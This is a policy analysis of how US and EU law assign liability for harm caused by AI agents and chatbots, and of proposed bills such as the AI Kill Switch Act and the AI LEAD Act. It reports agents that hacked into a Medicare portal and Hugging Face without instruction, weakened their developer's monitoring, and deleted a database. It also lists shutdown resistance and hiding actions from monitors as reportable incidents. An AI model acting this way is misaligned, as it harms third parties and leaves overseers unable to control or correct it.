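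Both legal systems leave most of the loss from the wrong charge with the shop. This is sensible because the shop can easily prevent such errors by making the agent ask for confirmation of any order above, say, €100. But the shop has a reason to do so only if customers complain. If the agent overcharged 50,000 people by €2 each, few would notice, and the shop might keep most of the €100,000.

### How regulators read existing law

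Regulators can act when each customer's loss is too small to be worth a lawsuit. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can pursue unfair business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant harm. In 2014, for example, Apple agreed to refund at least $32.5 million for purchases that children had made in apps without their parents' consent.

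Applying this test is close to working out who could have prevented the harm. The shop would find it difficult to blame a customer for an order she never made, because she could hardly have avoided it. It could more reasonably blame a customer who had read a clear summary of the order and pressed "confirm".

FTC chair Andrew Ferguson discussed AI agents at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, though his remarks are not an FTC rule. According to *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* (Hennis, 2026), he resisted describing agents as actors that "break loose" with wills of their own. He compared them to tools, and said that when a tool does what someone tells it to do, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He added that in cases where companies had described systems as acting beyond human control, later reviews had shown that the systems were carrying out someone's instructions.

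The comparison is useful against a company that blames its machine. It works less well when the instruction was harmless and the agent chose a harmful method. The OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare portal had a research task, and nobody had told it to break in. OpenAI was both its developer and its user, so Ferguson's approach still holds the right company responsible. In the fitness class case, it would hold the man who asked for a better place on the waiting list responsible, although he had not asked the assistant to remove anyone.

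Hennis interprets both Ferguson's remarks and European law as assigning liability to whoever has control, and gives an example that divides responsibility better. A sales team lets an agent edit its customer database and asks it to merge duplicate records. The agent merges two records that are not duplicates, and a customer's history disappears. The developer is responsible for any fault in how the agent matches records, and the team is responsible for letting the agent edit the database without a review step.

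The FTC can already act against companies that fail to disclose data breaches, and Hennis reports that Ferguson suggested it might use the same power against AI developers. Using that power might have more practical effect than the comparison with tools, because the organisations affected by the 2026 incidents complained mainly about late notice, and SB 53 would not have required a company to contact them.

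### Hacking laws and intent

The largest gap concerns agents that break into computers without anyone asking them to. The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers careless and even accidental damage, but only if someone first intentionally accessed the computer without authorisation. Australia's basic offence of unauthorised access to protected data requires a person to intend the access and know it is unauthorised. A 2013 EU directive does not require member states to punish unauthorised access unless it is intentional.

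A company can still break these laws by deliberately sending an agent into a system without authorisation. In March 2026, according to PYMNTS, an American court temporarily blocked Perplexity's shopping agent from using customers' Amazon accounts, because Amazon had not authorised the access, although the customers had. The case is on appeal. Perplexity knew its agent logged in to Amazon, so the dispute was about permission. In the Medicare breach, by contrast, OpenAI said it had not intended what its agent did, and the agent is not a person whose intentions a court can judge.

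AB 316 does not close this gap. It bars one defense in civil cases, but the claimant must still prove any intent the claim requires. California's hacking law lets victims sue, but they too must prove that the defendant knowingly accessed the computer without permission.

Legislators had good reasons to require intent for hacking offences, since otherwise someone who followed a bad link into another person's account could be a criminal. A company that runs thousands of AI agents, however, can expect some of them to exceed their limits, even if it cannot predict which. Most hacking laws do not make it an offence to fail to take reasonable care over that risk.

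Other laws only partly make up for this. A victim can sue for negligence, but may recover little if its losses are purely financial. The Product Liability Directive does not compensate businesses such as Hugging Face. The AI Act and SB 53 require the largest developers to manage the risk of losing control of a model, but a smaller company that gives someone else's agent too much access may have no comparable duty. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for AI model developers.

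Repeated incidents may make negligence easier to prove, because a company that has read about the breaches of 2026 can hardly claim that the next one was unforeseeable. They help less in proving hacking, because even a company that knowingly ran its agents without monitoring could say it never intended them to enter anyone's computer, and that may still be a good defence under the American hacking law.

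## Proposals for built-in safeguards and wider developer liability

American lawmakers and campaigners have proposed two main ways to fill gaps like these. Some bills would require a specific safeguard, such as the ability to shut a model down. Others would make developers pay for more of the harm their systems cause and let them decide how to prevent it.

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell argues that liability works better when a company knows more than a regulator about its risks and the cost of reducing them. Regulation works better when the company could not pay for all the harm it might do, or when its victims are unlikely to sue. A large AI developer fits both descriptions. It knows its models far better than any official does, but a model could cause more damage than the company is worth, or cost a million people a few dollars each, too little for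 most of them to sue over.

### A switch to turn models off

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill on 23 July 2026 that would require the largest AI companies to keep a working off switch. The draft text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to companies that offer others an AI system developed with more than $100 million of computing power and earn at least $500 million a year from it. These companies would have to be able to stop the model, cut off particular users and shut the whole system down. They would also have to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of learning about them.

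After such an incident, the department could order a company to restrict the model or shut it down. The company could ask the department to reconsider but would have to obey in the meantime. A company that broke the law could owe up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day if it defied an order. At the higher rate, a company with $500 million in annual revenue would owe a year's revenue in 25 days. A year at the lower rate would come to $730 million, which would ruin that company but would be only about 1.5% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $50 billion.

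The incidents that developers would have to report include a model resisting shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor, escaping control, or unintentionally causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The sponsors cite the Hugging Face breach as a reason for the bill, but OpenAI's agents were taking a test at the time, so OpenAI might not have had to report it. A regulator could argue that the agents were no longer being tested once they reached somebody else's computers. It would be better to write that into the bill than to leave it to a court.

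The two agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring in October were doing routine programming, so the bill fits them better. It would probably have made OpenAI report both, even without the increase in catastrophic risk that California's SB 53 requires before a company must report.

An off switch also helps only if someone notices the danger and is willing to use it. OpenAI's staff let its tests continue in June despite a security alert. The government's power to order a shutdown partly addresses that reluctance, but officials would usually depend on the company to tell them something was wrong. Some harm also happens too quickly for an off switch to prevent, as when a coding agent deleted a database in nine seconds.

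The bill would place no duties on ordinary users and would not require companies to warn the victims of an incident. It would also exempt the companies' confidential reports from public-records laws.

Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wants Congress to pass his AI kill switch bill before the newly elected members arrive in January (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*). The Senate had blocked Republican John Kennedy's attempt in September to speed up a kill switch bill (Mark, 2026, *Senate BLOCKS AI ‘kill switch’ bill*). Democrats won both chambers in November, which might help the bill, but President Trump had said he would become "Mr. Veto" if that happened (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*).

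### Limits on hacking and protections for children

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to change the American hacking law so that it covers AI agents that hack without being told to. Leonard Bailey, who used to lead a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not bring charges over such incidents under the current law (*The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, 2026).

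Under the senators' AI Agent Accountability Act, a developer would face criminal and civil liability if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent this. An agent's operator would be liable for knowingly letting it recklessly cause such damage. 葉 (2026) gives the fullest account of these duties in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* and also reports Murphy's view that executives might have to go to prison.

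This would remove the defence that nobody intended the break-in. In the Hugging Face case, the dispute would be over whether OpenAI acted reasonably in running its tests without monitors. A user who gave an agent a harmless task and had no reason to expect hacking would probably not be liable.

The bill specifies the danger but lets developers choose the safeguard, so it falls between the two approaches. Early reports differ on whether it had been introduced. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported on 1 October that the senators had introduced it, while *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* (LaCasse) described only plans to do so a day later.

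Sen. Josh Hawley's GUARD Act, from October 2025, would require companies that run chatbots to verify users' ages, and they could face criminal penalties if a chatbot drew children into sexually explicit conversations or encouraged them to harm themselves, according to Roll Call's *Senators unveil bipartisan chatbot child safety bill* (2025). The bill would also ban AI companions for minors and require chatbots to disclose that they are not human. By December 2025, at least 12 senators from both parties, including Hawley, supported it (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley's *Hawley Bill to Protect Children from AI Chatbots Gains New Cosponsors* (2025)).

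Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Brian Schatz, a Democrat, would give parents tools to supervise their children's use of AI. Parents know their own children and can allow more at 17 than at 12. But the tools protect only children whose parents set them up, and a teenager who is hiding suicidal thoughts may also hide the account. The GUARD Act would protect children even if their parents had never heard of the chatbot, but every adult would have to prove their age, and some teenagers would lose a companion that was doing them no harm.

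A company could combine the two by turning supervision on by default for every child, but it would then need age checks to know which users are children.

### Making developers pay for more of the harm

Hawley and the Democratic senator Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over them in federal court. Drug & Device Law (2025), a legal blog, lists four grounds for a claim: careless design, careless failure to warn, a broken promise about the product, and strict liability for a defect that makes the product unreasonably dangerous. Deployers would be liable if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary.

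If the rejected tenant sued under this bill and the letting agency had used the assistant as sold, the claim would be against the software firm. The agency could also be liable if it had retrained the assistant on its own past decisions or knowingly used it to turn away people with foreign names. But an agency that gave its clerk no time to check references has done neither. Only other laws, such as ordinary negligence, would give it a reason to change, although it may be the party that could prevent that kind of error at the lowest cost.

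Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act in October 2026. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. A software firm that had tested its assistant thoroughly could still have to pay. The draft would help the tenant only if it covers purely financial losses.

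The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technology, has written a model bill for lawmakers to adopt. The bill's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), compares building the most advanced models to blasting or storing explosives. Courts often impose strict liability for such activities because they remain dangerous even when people are careful.

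Under the model bill, developers of these models would be strictly liable if a model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure, or caused at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm could come from one event or add up over 12 months, so 100 separate deaths in a year could qualify. Victims would not have to prove a defect. If several such developers contributed to the harm, a victim could recover full damages from any one of them.

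Deployers and users would be exempt from this new liability but still subject to existing law. For example, an electricity company could be sued for negligence if it gave an agent control of its network without any precautions. Contracts that make customers cover a developer's losses, as an older version of OpenAI's business terms did, would be void in these cases.

| Proposal | What developers would owe | What falls to others | Stage |
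|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | A way to shut models down, and incident reports | Government decides when to order a shutdown | House bill, July 2026 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Reasonable safeguards against hacking | Operators must not run agents recklessly | Senators' proposal, autumn 2026 |
| GUARD Act | Age checks and no AI companions for minors | Adults prove their age | Senate bill, October 2025 |
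| AI LEAD Act | Compensation for defective products | Deployers pay for substantial changes and intentional misuse | Senate bill, September 2025 |
| CLAIM Act | Compensation even if they took reasonable care | Injured third parties have to sue | House draft, October 2026 |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Compensation for catastrophic harm | Deployers and users answer under existing law | Model text, July 2026 |

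The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill it has not passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### The administration's case for lawsuits

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Stanciuc reports that Bessent and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, argue that existing liability law works better than new rules. Their argument has considerable merit where companies understand their products better than officials do.

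Bessent's argument works only if the creators are liable, and under current law they often aren't when nobody intended a break-in or the loss is purely financial. So his reasoning supports something like the CLAIM Act better than it supports leaving the law unchanged.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, defended part of the administration's position at a Senate hearing on 30 September. He said judge-made law was "flexible and adaptable enough" to apply old principles to new situations, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. According to LaCasse's account of the hearing, Ohm proposed it for developers and deployers when a cyber incident involving AI causes death or serious physical injury.

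Hawley, who chaired the hearing, complained that AI executives admit their product is out of control and then add, "But we're not responsible for it". Most other Republicans on the panel worried more about losing to China. Senator Joni Ernst acknowledged the fears about AI but said the country must keep innovating. These concerns are a reason to avoid rules that slow American companies without making anyone safer, but they do not explain why accident victims should bear the losses.

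### Small firms and open models

Critics say these bills would burden companies too much. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* argues that the AI LEAD Act would make companies spend time and money "bubble-wrapping" their products instead of keeping America ahead. It makes the same objection to a bill from Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal. That bill would require the Energy Department to test and approve advanced systems before deployment, and companies that skipped this step would face fines of $1 million a day. Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, called it "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI".

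Lieu replies that his bill is different because it doesn't slow model development. He compared it to crash testing for cars in an interview reproduced in Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, goes further, saying that "Brakes are the reason cars go fast" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026)). Beall expects customers to trust companies that can stop their agents. If he is right, companies already have a commercial reason to build the switch, and the law matters mainly for those that would otherwise choose not to build one.

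The kill switch bill and the Future of Life Institute's proposal would have little effect on small firms, because both apply only to the largest models. Such thresholds can go out of date as developers learn to do more with less computing, so the kill switch bill requires the department to review every year which companies and systems are covered.

The AI LEAD Act is much broader. It covers software that uses algorithms or machine learning to make decisions or help people make them, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). That would include the tenant-screening assistant, even if a ten-person firm had built it. One lawsuit could bankrupt a firm that small, whether or not it had done anything wrong.

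In a companion proposal on product liability, the Future of Life Institute (2026) replies that small firms already carry too much of the risk, because large developers use contracts to pass it to companies that can't test or repair the underlying model. This is a fair point about faults in the model, but it doesn't address faults in the small firm's own work.

Lieu acknowledges that his bill as written does not cover open models, whose weights are public. A company could therefore escape part of the duty by publishing its weights, which would make a shutdown impossible. The Future of Life Institute's bill would instead make a developer that publishes its weights strictly liable for five years for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe that follows, even if somebody else had altered the model.

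Making developers liable for five years for what strangers do with their models could end open releases of the most powerful ones, since few companies would accept that risk. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have asked policymakers not to ban open models, which they say strengthen defences and increase transparency. Supporters of the liability rule can reply that the developer chose to give up control, knowing it could never get it back. Neither side has a good answer for foreign developers. An American court could order a Chinese company to pay, but the victims might never receive the money, while American competitors would have to take the liability seriously.

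### What happens to users' choices

Mandatory safeguards can restrict people who did not need them, and wider liability can encourage developers to build systems that refuse too many requests. In 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, proposed a bill that would protect developers from some lawsuits when trained professionals use their tools, unless the developers were reckless. Her office argued that the current rules expose developers to "unbounded legal risk even when trained professionals are using these tools", according to NBC News.

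Her argument is reasonable where the professional can check the result. A lawyer can look up a case that a chatbot cites, but a doctor often can't tell why a program marked one scan as healthy and another as suspicious. The doctor would have to answer for errors that only the developer could reduce.

A government shutdown of a model would affect users who had done nothing wrong, including any hospital or bank that relied on it. Something similar happened in June 2026, when the Commerce Department barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models because researchers had found a way around one model's safeguards. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut off all users because it could not check their nationality quickly enough. The department lifted the restrictions later that month.

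The kill switch bill includes provisions meant to limit this kind of damage. An order would have to be proportionate, which might mean slowing a model down instead of stopping it. When writing its rules, the department would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and whether companies should be able to move customers to a backup or an earlier version. Companies would have to tell users about an order as far as practicable. These provisions would not reassure foreign governments, which were already uneasy about Washington's power over models their citizens use, according to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

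### Duties that are hard to interpret

Another objection is that companies would not know what the law required. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, the AI LEAD Act could make a developer liable for a "manifestly unreasonable" design, but the bill does not expressly define that term. A court could also infer a defect from the kind of incident that occurred, without proof of a specific fault. It is less clear how this would apply to a chatbot that invents a reference than to a toaster that catches fire, because a jury would have to decide how frequent the chatbot's errors must be to count as a defect.

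The *kill switch* bill has a similar problem because it defines loss of control partly as an AI system pursuing a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended. Read literally, this could include every agent that follows an instruction hidden in a web page. A company with hundreds of millions of users might then have to file thousands of reports, and officials could miss an important one. The department could revise which companies and systems the law covers, but the bill does not let it revise the definition of an incident in the same way.

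Supporters of broad duties can answer that detailed ones are slow to put into practice, as the European Union's postponed rules for high-risk systems show. The Senate Judiciary Committee presents the AI LEAD Act's lack of prescribed steps as an advantage. Vered Horesh of Bria AI, a company that endorsed the bill, instead values it for "creating clear, transparent standards for responsible development" (Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*). But the bill can't set very clear standards without prescribing steps, so any clear standards would have to come from courts, one case at a time.

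Courts would also have to decide who was at fault for a defect. *AI as a Product*, an article in the UIC Law Library's collection of the same name, points out that a chatbot can be safe at launch and become harmful later, and that developers, data suppliers, deployers and users may all have contributed. The AI LEAD Act's rule about substantial changes settles the easy cases, but it is less clear whether a letting agency that adds two sentences to an assistant's instructions has changed it substantially.

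### Harm that money cannot undo

Liability applies only after somebody has been hurt, but the Future of Life Institute expects the prospect of paying damages to make developers improve their models before release. This is plausible for harms that are frequent and easy to trace, but less so when a verdict takes six years, as it did for Tesla. By then, the managers who took the risk may have left, and an AI company releases several models in a single year.

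A company also cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $2 billion runs a one-in-a-thousand risk each year of causing $50 billion of damage. A better safeguard would halve that risk for $20 million a year. Society would benefit, because the safeguard would prevent an average of $25 million of harm a year. But the company can lose only $2 billion, so the safeguard would save it an average of just $1 million a year. Even under strict liability, the company would be better off financially without the safeguard.

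Some of the proposals partly address the risk that a developer can't pay damages. According to Barnes & Thornburg, the AI LEAD Act would let a deployer ask a court to dismiss the case against it if the developer is available and solvent. A victim may therefore still be able to sue the deployer if the developer has gone bankrupt. The Future of Life Institute's proposal would let victims collect from any of the frontier developers involved. The threat of prison in Murphy's proposal would matter to executives even if their company had no money left.

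Compulsory insurance might help more, because an insurer would inspect a company's safeguards before covering it. The summary of the institute's model bill includes no such requirement and describes the harm as too large for any insurer to cover. If that is right, no amount of liability can make a developer take the full loss into account.

A rule requiring the $20 million safeguard would solve the problem in this example if officials knew which safeguard to require. At present they would have to rely heavily on what the companies told them. As a remedy, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, asked Congress at the September hearing to consider requiring developers to give qualified independent researchers the same access as employees, so that the researchers could test models throughout development.
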